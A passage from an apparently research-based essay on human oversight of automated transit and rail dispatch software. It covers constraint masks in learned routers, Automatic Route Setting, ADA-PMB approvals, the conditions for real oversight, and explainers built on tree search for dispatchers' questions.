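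A mask enforces only the rules someone has put into it. Jacobsen and colleagues include a maximum ride time in their problem statement but not in the mask rules they list. In their larger tests, the time windows limit rides indirectly. Each pick-up and drop-off window is 15 minutes long and the two are offset by the direct travel time, so a ride can exceed the direct journey by about 15 minutes at most. An agency with wider windows would lose that protection. In a test with 250 requests, the model served everyone but averaged about 30 seconds of lateness per request, which is hard to reconcile with a mask that blocks late stops.

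Even a complete set of rules can fail if the mask checks only one stop ahead. Suppose that at 9:00 a van is ten minutes from each of two stops, which are 15 minutes apart. The first stop is open until 10:00 and the second until 9:15. The van can go to the first stop without breaking any limit, arriving at 9:10, but it then cannot reach the second before 9:25. To rule out every such trap, the mask would have to check all the ways the route could continue, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of stops grows. Trains can get trapped in the same way. Castagna and colleagues masked their simulated trains' actions to leave only locally feasible moves, but some trains still ended in deadlock, unable to move for the rest of the run. The deadlock rate stayed below 5%.

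In *LMask*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a routing program that backtracks when it reaches a dead end. It returns to the previous stop, rules out the choice it made there and tries another. They prove that if a feasible route exists and backtracking is unlimited, every route the program produces is feasible. In practice, they limit backtracking. Once the program reaches the limit, it may choose any unvisited stop so that it can complete the route, but the route is no longer guaranteed to be feasible.

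In tests on difficult problems with one vehicle, 100 stops and tight time windows, 0.00% of LMask's routes were infeasible, compared with 31.74% and 13.59% for two versions of an earlier learned method. LMask took 18 seconds for the whole test set, while a conventional solver took 4.3 hours and found routes about 0.2% shorter.

Strict masks can also get in the way of learning. In *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that in problems with several kinds of limit, a strict mask removed more than 60% of the possible stops and kept the model from discovering better routes. Their program trains one part to build routes and another to repair them in a few steps. On 10,000 single-vehicle problems with 100 stops and time windows, it failed to find a feasible route in 0.02% of cases. When they trained it on loose time windows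 and tested it on tight ones, it failed in 3.52% of cases, compared with 31.37% for the earlier learned method. An agency that shortens its pick-up windows would be making this kind of change and should not assume that the old failure rate still applies.

A transit agency can tolerate a failure rate of two in 10,000 if its software detects the failures. Finding a feasible route can be very hard, but a short program can easily check a finished one by adding up the times and passenger numbers stop by stop. If a learned router's plan fails that check, the software can pass the request to a conventional solver or a dispatcher. This protects riders better than a low average failure rate does, because drivers never receive a plan that failed the check.

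### When a plan has passed every check

When a plan passes every check, the service is most likely to stay within the limits that do not depend on time. If a van has eight seats and the check finds no more than eight riders on any part of the route, traffic delays will not put it over capacity. An unbooked companion could, but that is a booking error.

The timing check relies on information about the network that is already slightly old. A train travelling at 120 km/h covers two kilometres in the 60 seconds ADA-PMB's solver may take, and could pass the station where the plan had it wait. To catch such changes, ADA-PMB makes a final comparison with the current situation. More time passes while the dispatcher considers the recommendation, so the display also shows how long is left to carry it out.

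Wrong travel-time estimates can do more damage than old positions. Most of the experiments in *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* used travel times for free-flowing traffic. The paper also includes a congested version, based on traffic data for Chattanooga, in which speeds were on average 30% lower. At those speeds, a ride planned at 45 minutes for free-flowing traffic would take about 64 minutes, so it would meet a 60-minute limit when planned but exceed it in practice.

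Their congestion test gave every method the updated travel times, so it measures how many requests the software can serve when it knows about the congestion. It does not show what would happen to that rider. Jacobsen and colleagues did test unexpected delays, by making each journey randomly longer than its estimate, by about 8% on average. Their model still completed every request in 2,000 test cases. But they planned the vehicles one after another, basing each plan on what had happened to the vehicles before it, and they call this an optimistic benchmark. A completed request can also still be late, and 8% is mild compared with the congestion in Chattanooga.

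A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close a plan is to failing. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* gives an example of a more useful result. In about 10% of roughly 150 simulated futures, the recommended van missed the rider's requested drop-off time, with delays of 19 to 27 minutes. A dispatcher could weigh that risk against the alternatives, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated travel times and requests are.

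Some limits are missing from the software. *Offline Vehicle Routing Problem with Online Bookings* (2022) used paratransit data from Chattanooga, where the agency had not recorded the range of pick-up times riders asked for because staff took bookings by phone. The paper instead assumed a three-hour window centred on the scheduled pick-up. This was reasonable for an experiment, but in live service a program with that setting could move a pick-up by 90 minutes without reporting a breach, even though US rules do not let an agency insist on a change of more than an hour. Similarly, ADA-PMB does not check whether two journeys need the same train or crew, partly because the data are unavailable, so it could recommend a departure that has no driver.

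Finally, dispatchers may move trips between vans after the software has checked the plan, and two such edits can conflict just as two automatic changes can. For example, one dispatcher may add a rider to a van at 10:02 and a colleague may add another to the same van at 10:04, when each saw enough spare time for only one more rider. After every edit that moves a trip, the software should repeat the full check on both vans' routes, using their current positions. If the new plan breaks a limit, the software should show the dispatcher which rider is affected before the change goes to the driver.

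## What it takes for a controller to oversee the software

Software can recheck a plan after every change, but only against the limits and data it has. Agencies rely on controllers to catch problems those checks miss, such as a broken wheelchair lift that nobody has logged. *Oversight* is an arrangement that lets a person find out what the software has decided or is about to decide, judge whether the decision suits the situation, and change it or its effects.

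Oversight takes more than *monitoring*, which is only watching. It also differs from *responsibility*, which is having to answer for the result. A dispatcher can be responsible for an afternoon's trips even if the software moved 200 of them between vans and the dispatcher looked at none of those changes.

Oversight takes four main forms:

- *Approving each recommendation.* Nothing happens until a person agrees. DB InfraGO's train dispatchers use ADA-PMB in this way.
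- *Letting the software act, with power to intervene.* The software carries out its decisions unless someone stops it. Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which British signallers use, is an example.
- *Handling only exceptions.* The software deals with routine cases and leaves the rest to a person. A paratransit project in South Dakota came close to this.
- *Reviewing afterwards.* A person examines past decisions in order to correct the software or its settings. Transit offers few documented cases, and the nearest is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that dispatchers can give ADA-PMB's recommendations.

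The forms of oversight differ in what happens when a busy controller does nothing. A recommendation lapses if nobody approves it, whereas ARS goes ahead. Staff who handle only exceptions depend on the software to identify them, so they never see a bad decision that it treats as routine. A review comes too late for the rider or train concerned, but it can uncover patterns that no single decision reveals, such as a tendency to delay one company's trains. ADA-PMB's ratings are a weak basis for that kind of review because they are anonymous, so nobody can ask a dispatcher what was wrong.

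### Automatic Route Setting on British railways

To send a train through a junction, a signaller sets a route, which moves the points and clears the signals. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with one already set. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson's *Impact of Automation*, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable and the trains' positions and delays to work out which train should go first, and then sets the routes. Because the interlocking still applies, a poor choice by ARS normally delays trains and does not put two of them on the same stretch of track.

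ARS does not show what it will do next. A signaller who wants trains to run in a different order has to predict what ARS will do and act first, either by setting another route by hand or by placing a *reminder*. This is a marker on the signaller's screen that prevents both people and ARS from setting a route to or from a particular signal. Reminders are meant for safety, such as protecting a closed section of track, but signallers often use them just to stop ARS from setting a route. For example, if a signaller expects ARS to send a stopping train through a junction ahead of a late express, they can put a reminder on the signal in front of the stopping train, let the express through, and then remove the reminder.

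The trick works, but it is a crude instruction. The reminder blocks one move without telling ARS what the signaller wants instead, and the signaller has to remember to remove it. In earlier research, Balfe and colleagues found that automation had reduced signallers' physical work but may have increased their mental work, because they had to predict what ARS would do.

Golightly and Dadashi's *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* lists ten design principles that came out of research on ARS. Two of them are that people should be able to direct the automation easily and efficiently, and that they should get enough feedback to know what state it is in. Signallers rely on a safety device to steer ARS, which suggests that it falls short on the first principle. It fails on the second because it doesn't show them which route it will set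 next.

Drivers can be surprised too. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* recalls that the inquiry into the fatal 1999 Ladbroke Grove collision, near London's Paddington station, heard evidence that ingenious routing by automatic route setting (ARS) could make driving there difficult. An unexpected route through a busy station approach could disconcert even an experienced driver.

### Approving ADA-PMB's recommendations

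Each ADA-PMB recommendation gives the trains, the place and the time left to act, so the dispatcher does not have to guess what the software is proposing. But to use it, the dispatcher must read a separate window, find the trains and telephone the signal setter. This takes so long that recommendations go unused when the dispatcher is under heavy pressure, though Zieger and Richta do not say how many.

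Suppose a dispatcher needs 30 seconds to read and judge a recommendation, 20 seconds to find the trains, and a minute to make the phone call. Eight conflicts would then take almost 15 minutes, which is most of ADA-PMB's usual 20-minute horizon, so some options would disappear while the dispatcher was still on the phone about others. These timings are invented, but the problem is real, and it is awkward for an assistant meant to help when conflicts are dense.

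In the planned version, a warning symbol in the main control system marks a conflict and opens the recommendation and its effects. The dispatcher and the signal setter can each respond with a click, and they need to talk only if they disagree. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, reporting on a conference in November 2025, gives December 2026 as the target for moving the recommendations into the dispatchers' screens. The digital link with signalling staff is due by the end of 2027. Zieger and Richta add that the work depends on a new control system, PRISMA, going live first.

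In the calculation above, the new design would cut the time for eight conflicts from almost 15 minutes to about four. All of the saving comes from less searching and telephoning, so the dispatcher has no more time to think about each case than before. A single click also makes it easier to accept a recommendation without thinking about it.

How much protection a second acceptance adds depends on whether the signal setter judges independently of the dispatcher. If each misses one bad recommendation in five and they judge independently, one in 25 gets past both. If the signal setter assumes that the dispatcher has already checked, one in five still gets through. The second check is most useful when the signal setter knows something that the dispatcher does not, and Zieger and Richta expect telephone calls to continue for questions of local knowledge. Parts of the line between Munich and Lindau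 have no separate dispatcher, so one signaller receives the recommendation, makes the decision and carries it out.

### The 85–90% figure from South Dakota

Prairie Hills Transit runs 55 vehicles across nine rural counties in South Dakota. In April 2022 it began using Dispatch360, QRyde software that assigns same-day trips, reassigns late ones and notifies passengers. *Providing a Dynamic, Data-Driven Micro-Transit Service with Smart Dispatch Using Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2024) describes two ways to use it. Dispatchers can press "Ask SAM" to find the best place for a trip, or they can let the system run continuously and resolve late trips without them, which comes close to having dispatchers handle only exceptions.

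The project does not prove that software can take over most dispatch decisions. The Federal Transit Administration's *Providing a Dynamic, Data-Driven Micro Transit Service with Smart Dispatch* (2024), a short summary of the project, lists among the benefits already achieved that real-time data could drive as many as 85–90% of decisions, with dispatchers less involved. Johnson's full account gives the same figure in the plans, as something the system *should* allow. Johnson does not report how many decisions dispatchers made, approved or left to the software.

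A dispatcher can still make a decision that is "driven by real-time data", for instance by checking a van's current position and pressing "Ask SAM". So even if the 85–90% had been measured, it would not be the share of decisions made without a person.

Johnson reports that the agency carried out 111,630 trips in 2022, up from 101,953 the year before, while the share of late pick-ups fell from 11.6% to 10.5%. That is encouraging, but the software was in use for only part of 2022 and there was no comparison group. Johnson also thanks the software company for both building the system and conducting the project's independent evaluation.

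### An experiment with three levels of automation

Balfe and colleagues tested how signallers' work changes as the software takes on more of it. The participants were six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. They used the signal box's training simulator and controlled an area they knew from their daily work.

Each signaller worked through the same half-hour of timetable three times. In the manual condition, the signaller set every route. In the second, the signaller could set up *auto-routes*, which send every arriving train along a fixed path until someone cancels them. In the third, ARS set the routes. The order varied between signallers. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so that the signaller had to send trains around it.

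The simulator scored each run against the timetable. Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Condition | Average timetable score | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 75.2% | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| Auto-routes | 81.8% | 3.31 | 4.37 |
| ARS | 84.8% | 1.77 | 3.69 |

Scores were highest and varied least between signallers with ARS. Auto-routes gave about two-thirds of ARS's improvement over manual work, although they do not decide which train goes first. The difference between auto-routes and ARS was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sparing signallers the physical work of setting routes.

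Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, but it rose most steeply when the platform closed. Before the closure, the signallers had little to do. Afterwards, they had to take over part of the area, protect the closed platform and keep ARS from sending trains there. They spent about 14 seconds of each quarter-hour on reminders with ARS, compared with two or three seconds in the other conditions.

The researchers also recorded how the signallers watched their screens. With ARS, they spent an average of six minutes in every 15 leaning back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they set every route themselves, though this varied widely between people. When the platform closed, they sat up and became more active. Dividing attention this way is sensible when someone reports the problem, as a researcher did with the closure, but nobody alerts signallers to a bad routing decision on an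 ordinary afternoon.

The study has limits, most of which Balfe and colleagues point out. It had only six participants, and half an hour is short compared with a shift. The simulator gave one score for the whole run, so we can't tell how much of ARS's advantage lasted through the disruption. The researchers also didn't measure how often ARS would have chosen wrongly if left alone. Every run had a signaller, so the experiment shows that signallers did well with ARS, but not how much their oversight added.

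### Does approval amount to control?

Approving the software's decisions gives a person control over them only if that person would notice a bad recommendation and stop it. A dispatcher could approve every decision by clicking "accept" all day without reading anything. Noticing and stopping bad recommendations requires information, time, competence, authority and willingness. An agency that argues its decisions are under human control because a person approves each one is assuming that the person has all five.

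A controller needs *information* about both the software's decision and the situation. ADA-PMB's dispatchers can see what it proposes, but they may have to find out whether a train has a crew, because the software does not check. Signallers using ARS cannot see its next decision. They may know that its rules do not cover every disruption, or every timetable change made since engineers wrote them, but not know which train will be affected. Dispatch360's map uses colours to mark vehicles that are off route or off schedule. This helps a dispatcher find a late van, but the colours do not show when a van is following a badly chosen route on schedule.

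ADA-PMB's present procedure does not give the controller enough *time*. In South Dakota, the automation leaves less time by design. Johnson reports that a trip added to a driver's list now appears on the driver's tablet in under 10 seconds, down from 45. This is good for the service, but if the software moves trips by itself, a dispatcher has less than 10 seconds to stop a change before the driver sees it. After that, the dispatcher has to correct the decision when a van may already be on its way.

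*Competence* depends on what the controller has to judge. A dispatcher can often see that a plan will not work, for example because the only lift at a station is broken, but has much more difficulty seeing that a workable plan is worse than one that nobody has proposed. ADA-PMB's solver compares far more combinations than a dispatcher could in a minute, so the dispatcher's approval is weak evidence that a plan is the best available, though better evidence that it will work in practice.

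Controllers usually have the formal authority to refuse. DB InfraGO's dispatchers can reject any recommendation, and British signallers can switch ARS off. But Golightly and Dadashi note that some workstations and timetables rely on the efficiency of working automation, so switching it off can threaten the service. If an agency gives one signaller an area that is only manageable with ARS, that signaller will struggle to work without it on a busy day.

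The last condition is *willingness*, which depends partly on how far controllers trust the software. Golightly and Dadashi report that signallers have been reluctant to work with automation, and have even turned it off, when they could not tell what it was going to do or intervene in time. Controllers can also trust the software too much and accept everything it suggests. This is harder to spot, because an agency that measures only the acceptance rate can't distinguish these controllers from those who check carefully and agree.

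All five conditions have to hold at once for each decision. A dispatcher may meet all five in the late morning, when service is quiet, but have too little time at rush hour, even if the other four conditions still hold. The claim that decisions are under human control may therefore be false when those decisions affect the most people.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, but leave people to do the parts that designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The person then has to watch a system that seldom goes wrong, and people do this badly for long periods. When the system does go wrong, the person must take over at the most difficult moment, with skills that have faded from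 lack of use. If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot properly check those decisions as they happen.

The signalling experiment fits part of this account. The signallers using ARS had little to do until the platform closed, and then their workload doubled. But the experiment is also the best evidence from transit against Bainbridge's argument, because it shows that automation can leave a person more capacity for the difficult part of a disruption if it keeps working. Even after the closure, the signallers rated their workload with ARS at 3.69, lower than the 4.40 they gave manual work on an undisturbed railway. ARS kept setting routes in the rest of the area while they dealt with the platform.

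The reply does not answer Bainbridge's point about skill. These signallers had years of experience, and a half-hour test cannot show what happens to people who start their careers with ARS and seldom set routes by hand. Regular simulator practice may slow the loss of skill, and the London signal box already used its simulator for refresher training. Bainbridge anticipated this need, arguing that the most reliable automation may require the greatest investment in training because people get the least practice on the job.

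*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) argues that as an AI system improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, and concludes that people are not suited to supervising such systems or taking responsibility for their recommendations. This seems too sweeping for transit, since a dispatcher does not need to understand a solver to know that a road has flooded. The argument is more convincing as an objection to asking one dispatcher to vouch for the whole plan.

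### Green's objection to oversight as a policy

Ben Green makes a related criticism of lawmakers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies give agencies and vendors a reason to use faulty algorithms, since a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. That person may also take the blame. A legal duty of human oversight, where one applies, does not by itself give a controller more time or better information.

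Transit controllers can get faster feedback than decision-makers in the courts and welfare offices that dominate the debate over human oversight. A signaller sees within minutes whether a train lost time, while a judge who relies on a risk score may wait years to learn whether it was right, if ever. The signaller may therefore have a better chance to learn when the software goes wrong, but sees only what happened after the chosen decision. If an express loses four minutes, the signaller cannot see whether it would have lost six under the alternative.

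Whether an imperfect check is better than none depends on how many good recommendations the controller rejects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, and a dispatcher catches half of them but also rejects 5% of the good ones. The dispatcher then stops 10 bad decisions and 49 good ones, so the check is worthwhile only if a bad decision does at least about five times as much harm as the loss of a good one. It probably does if it strands a disabled rider at a clinic, but it may not if the choice is between two train orders that differ by a minute.

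Green's proposal leaves people in these decisions but requires an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. A railway could produce some of that evidence fairly easily by inserting bad recommendations into a simulator session and counting how many the dispatchers catch, first with two conflicts on the screen and then with ten.

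### Changing the controller's role

If supervising finished decisions is the wrong job for a person, an agency could offer a different one. This is the idea behind much of AI4REALNET, a European research project on railways, power grids and air traffic. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out the project's three ways to divide the work:

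- In *AI-assisted full human control*, the software gathers and analyses information and may suggest options, but a person carries out every action.
- In *joint decision-making*, the person and the software can both decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
- In *full AI-based control*, the software acts through simple, separate functions that the person combines and directs. If something fails, the person must be able to take over in detail.

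ADA-PMB belongs to the first of these. ARS is harder to place because it shares control with the signaller, as in joint decision-making, but lacks the two-way communication that Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider necessary. They think no single division of work suits every situation, and they apply the framework to a power-grid tool that offers users several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Users have to choose between the plans and can't simply click "accept", but comparing them takes time that a train dispatcher may not have.

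Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, develop the third option for railway traffic controllers. They call the simple functions *primitives*. A good primitive has a clear purpose, works in a way a person can follow, and is neither too broad nor too narrow. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it hides several trade-offs in one step. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time is a good one because the controller can state the rule and check the result. The controller sets the strategy and priorities and uses the primitives for the routine work.

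Auto-routes come close to being a primitive that signallers already use, because an auto-route does one thing and the signaller knows exactly what that is. In the London experiment, auto-routes delivered much of the benefit of ARS, and workload rose less than with ARS when the platform closed. This gives some support for using primitives, although the experiment was not designed to test this. The main doubt is whether primitives can work on a dense network. ADA-PMB's solver is useful because it considers many trains together, and a controller who has to combine the results of a dozen simple functions may lose that advantage or run out of time.

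Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested their primitives. Schneider (2026) has tried a related design in five simulated railway scenarios. The design's dispatching rules always give the same result for the same situation. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for a decision and adjust the settings within fixed limits.

AI4REALNET has not yet reported results with railway dispatchers. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*, the project's progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring workload and trust. The only publication on CORDIS's list for the project with a user evaluation in its title is about a power-grid tool. The project runs until March 2027, according to FHNW, the Swiss university where Dettling and Zinsli work.

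## Asking why, and challenging a recommendation

A controller who doubts a recommendation can ask for a reason, contest the decision or override it. *Asking* requests information. *Contesting* means giving grounds for thinking the decision is wrong, so that a person or a program looks at it again. *Overriding* replaces the software's decision with the controller's own. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on the regulation of public-sector AI, makes a similar distinction between the first two. It treats explainability as information about a system's logic, and contestability as the ability of users, affected people and third parties to challenge the system's decisions.

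In the invented case with three vans, the software sends Van C to a wheelchair user who has booked a 10:00 pick-up. The dispatcher asks why it did not choose Van B and learns that another passenger on that van would then ride for 65 minutes, five more than the agency allows. Asking does not change the assignment. If the dispatcher replies that the other passenger cancelled an hour ago, they are contesting the decision, and the software should recalculate. The dispatcher can also override the decision by dragging the trip onto Van B, which doesn't require an explanation. The wheelchair user could ask about the decision and contest it by telephone, but cannot override it.

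### How the Vanderbilt explainer works

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* describes a program, built mainly at Vanderbilt University, that answers dispatchers' questions about the assignments a Monte Carlo tree search recommends. The search leaves behind a tree. Each node is a possible state of the fleet, and each branch leads to a state that might follow. The explainer reads this tree once the search has finished. It accepts three kinds of question:

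- A *factual* question concerns the recommended van, for instance whether it will drop the passenger off too late.
- A *contrastive* question asks "why this and not that?", for instance why a nearer van did not get the trip.
- A *"what if"* question asks for more information about an option that the search may have neglected.

The dispatcher chooses a question from a list and fills in the blanks, such as the passenger and the other vehicle. This excludes any question the researchers did not foresee, but writing questions in a blank text box can also be difficult. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay users in a pilot study often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the paper's planning assistant suggests some.

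The Vanderbilt program then works in these steps:

1. It identifies the kind of question, which determines what to test. In the paper's main examples, a factual question needs one test, a contrastive question three and a "what if" question four.
2. It writes each test as a formula in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures.
3. If the question is a "what if", it finds the neglected option in the tree and runs the search again from that node, which adds new futures.
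4. It goes through the tree and marks every node that fails a test, along with the size of the failure, such as the number of minutes late.
5. It calculates how often the failures occur, their average size and their range, and inserts these figures into a sentence that the researchers wrote in advance.

The appendix includes a sample answer explaining why another van did not get the trip. It gives the recommended van a score of 192 and the other van 35, and it lists improvements of more than 400% in the service rate and more than 450% in punctuality from using the recommended van. These figures are hard to use. Taken literally, an improvement of more than 400% means that choosing the other van would cut the number of trips served to less than a fifth, which is a large effect to attribute to one rider's assignment. The answer also does not identify the trips that would be lost.

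The sample answer to a "what if" question is better. The program examined 74 new futures and found that the other van might deliver the passenger about 33 minutes early, as it did in 84% of them. A dispatcher can act on that, for example by calling the clinic to ask whether it will be open.

In the published pseudocode, the program answers all the questions and then applies its original recommendation to the route. The pseudocode has no step for the dispatcher to object or for the program to change its recommendation, even though one of the template questions is whether further evaluation of another option would change it.

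### Reading a formula aloud

Each formula in computation tree logic starts with a pair of letters. The first is A if the statement must hold on all branches, or E (for "exists") if it must hold on at least one. The second is G (for "globally") if the statement must hold at every point along a branch, or F (for "future") if it must hold at some point.

| Pair | Meaning | Example from dispatch |
|---|---|---|
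| AG | On every branch, at every point | The van never carries more people than it has places |
| AF | On every branch, sooner or later | Whatever happens, the rider gets dropped off |
| EG | On at least one branch, at every point | There is a future in which the van never falls behind |
| EF | On at least one branch, sooner or later | The rider could end up late |

The test for a late drop-off is

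AG(estimated drop-off ≤ requested drop-off + allowance).

The formula is true if, at every point on every branch, the estimated drop-off is no later than the requested drop-off plus the allowance. If a rider asks to arrive by 5:33 and the allowance is 15 minutes, a single branch with an estimated drop-off of 5:49 makes the formula false.

The answer to a question can depend on how it is translated into a formula. In its introduction, *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* translates "will the passenger be late?" as AG(late), meaning that the passenger is late on every branch. Its method section uses AG(on time) instead. If the passenger is late on 15 of 150 branches, both formulas are false. A program could take the first result to mean that the passenger is not expected to be late, and the second to mean that the passenger may well be. The method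 section's formula is safer because one late arrival is enough to trigger a warning.

### "Why not Van A?" and "Why not Van B?"

To answer a contrastive question (why this van and not another), the explainer checks whether the other van would pick the rider up on time, drop the rider off on time and stay within capacity. According to the paper, it checks for violations of hard constraints first and considers efficiency only if it finds none.

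Van A is the nearest, but another rider occupies its wheelchair position until 10:40. The capacity test detects this only if the software counts wheelchair positions separately. If it does, boarding before 10:40 fails the capacity test, and waiting until 10:40 fails the pick-up test because the window closes at 10:30. A good answer would combine both reasons: "Van A has no free wheelchair position until 10:40, ten minutes after the pick-up window closes."

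Van B can reach the rider at 10:20 and has a free position, so it passes all three tests if the drop-off is also on time. The planner rejected it because of the other passenger's 65-minute ride, but none of the three formulas checks ride time. This gap is surprising because maximum ride time is one of the planner's two hard constraints.

The explainer could even report no breach for a van that the planner had ruled out for breaking a limit. The planner considers only valid assignments, so the tree may have no branch for Van B. A program that looks for failing nodes would then find none, and an "on every branch" formula would be true because there are no branches to check. The paper does not describe how the program handles this case.

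The fourth test, which the explainer adds for "what if" questions, requires the total travel time to stay within a "reasonable timeframe". It would catch the problem if the agency set that limit at 60 minutes and the test covered every passenger on board. But the paper classifies it as a test of "soundness", separate from the hard constraints, and does not specify whose travel time it measures.

This is easy to repair, because the framework can take further formulas of the same form. For every passenger j on the van, the missing test is

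AG(drop-off time(j) − pick-up time(j) ≤ T_max).

The answer to "Why not Van B?" could then be "Another passenger would be on board for 65 minutes, five more than the agency's limit." Identifying the limit as the agency's helps because the dispatcher may be allowed to relax it.

If Van C breaks down, the dispatcher needs to know which goals would have to be dropped. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a program that finds the smallest groups of goals that cannot all be met together, and the smallest sets of goals to drop so that the rest can be. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash, so dropping either one solves the problem. With Van C gone, the clash is between picking the rider up by 10:30 and keeping the other passenger's ride under 60 minutes. The dispatcher can use Van A by dropping the first goal or Van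 B by dropping the second. This is much more helpful than a message that no plan is feasible. The number of clashing groups can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a program that covered a whole afternoon's trips would have to show only a few.

### What 82 people thought of the explanations

The Vanderbilt team tested its explainer in an online survey. As *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* reports, 82 people went through five scenarios: delayed arrivals, early arrivals, alternative plans that broke a rule, a larger fleet, and a distant van that the software preferred to a nearer one. In each scenario they saw the software's recommendation and then three ways of explaining it:

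- a map of the vehicles and passengers that also marked any rule violations, similar to a current dispatch screen
- a diagram of the search tree with its states, actions and scores
- the new explainer, from which they could choose as many questions as they liked

Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale for whether they understood it, whether it was satisfying, whether it seemed complete, and whether it helped them judge the algorithm's reliability. The explainer got the highest average on all four measures in every scenario. It did best with people who knew nothing about tree search, but those who knew the method also preferred it.

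The study's participants were probably not dispatchers. The researchers recruited them through a mass email list and their institute's Slack, and the appendix does not mention any dispatchers. About 73% were unfamiliar with paratransit, and around 60% had at least a basic knowledge of Monte Carlo tree search, which would be very unusual among dispatchers.

The study shows that people liked the explanations. It can't show that the explanations lead to better decisions, because participants did not have to accept or reject recommendations, and the researchers did not plant bad ones for them to catch. The comparison also favoured the explanations, because neither the map nor the tree diagram gave reasons in sentences. A clear paragraph with the wrong numbers might have scored just as well. One participant liked the last scenario because "it clearly explains that vehicle 3 should be taken over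 vehicle 1", which would be a bad result if vehicle 3 was the wrong choice.

Participants also rated each kind of question separately. The paper highlights contrastive questions as having the most sufficient detail, but in its overall results they have the lowest average of the three, at 4.28, compared with 4.33 for factual questions and 4.35 for "what if" questions. These differences mean very little because the standard deviations are between 0.8 and 1.0.

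Participants mostly chose factual questions in the first three scenarios and turned more to contrastive ones in the last two, which had more vans. The researchers conclude that contrastive explanations become more useful as the decision gets harder. This is plausible, but the reason may be simpler. The sample screen lists one "why not" question for each alternative van, so a larger fleet gives people more of them to click.

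A more informative test would give working dispatchers a mix of good and bad recommendations and compare how accurately and quickly they tell them apart with the explainer and with the map. The survey also did not settle the separate question of whether understanding the software is correlated with trusting it.

### Questions in the dispatcher's own words

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, extend the explainer with language models so that dispatchers can type any question. One language model sorts the question. If the question is about a particular decision, the model matches it to one of 26 types and writes the variables and logic to test, guided by examples for that type. Conventional code then retrieves the evidence from the search tree. Some questions need only a value from one node, others need an average over many nodes,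 and the hardest need a logical comparison of two branches. For general questions about paratransit or the search method, the program looks up passages in a knowledge base of about 3,000 words. A language model then turns the evidence into a reply, and the dispatcher can ask follow-up questions.

The researchers wrote 620 test questions with reference answers and ran each question three times. They scored the replies with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On the first answer, the framework scored 72% with a GPT model and 68% with Llama 3.1, compared with 42% and 26% for the language models alone. The framework's scores rose to 81% and 83% when the measure covered three answers, but a busy dispatcher will usually read only one.

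At a 72% pass rate, more than a quarter of first answers still fail. This is only a rough error rate, because FactCC is itself a program and can wrongly pass or fail an answer. The language models tested are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better with or without the framework. The test did not involve any users.

Even with better language models, this design can still give an accurate answer to the wrong question. Suppose a dispatcher asks, "Will she miss her appointment?" and the language model turns this into a test of the pick-up time. The tree can then answer correctly about the pick-up without addressing the appointment. A simple precaution is to display the test with the answer, for example "Checked: drop-off no later than 10:45". *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider field, considers language models well suited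 to passing dispatchers' requests to a solver, but similarly recommends interfaces that turn those requests into something a program can check.

*LogiEx* (2026) adds what it calls human-guided search, in which a "what if" question starts a new search under conditions the user sets. This is closer to contesting a decision, because the user can change what the software works on. The evidence is again about preferences. In user studies, practitioners who work with cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical operations, preferred *LogiEx* to the other forms of explanation.

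All these versions depend on formulas and question types that experts wrote by hand. If an agency introduces a new rule, such as a ban on two particular riders sharing a van, someone has to add it to the explainer as well as the planner. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, try to avoid this by letting a language model work directly from the recorded search tree. The model identifies what the question is about, and a separate check determines whether the tree has enough evidence to answer it. If it doesn't, the program extends the search from the relevant node. The language model then writes an answer from the recorded statistics, such as how often the search visited each option and how risky each one looked.

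The researchers tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a player crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. The game has no vans, riders or time windows. Of 21 explanations, 15 passed all the checks, which covered only whether the explanation mentioned the chosen move, its risk and the move the user had asked about. The program also misidentified the move the user was asking about in six of the 21 cases.

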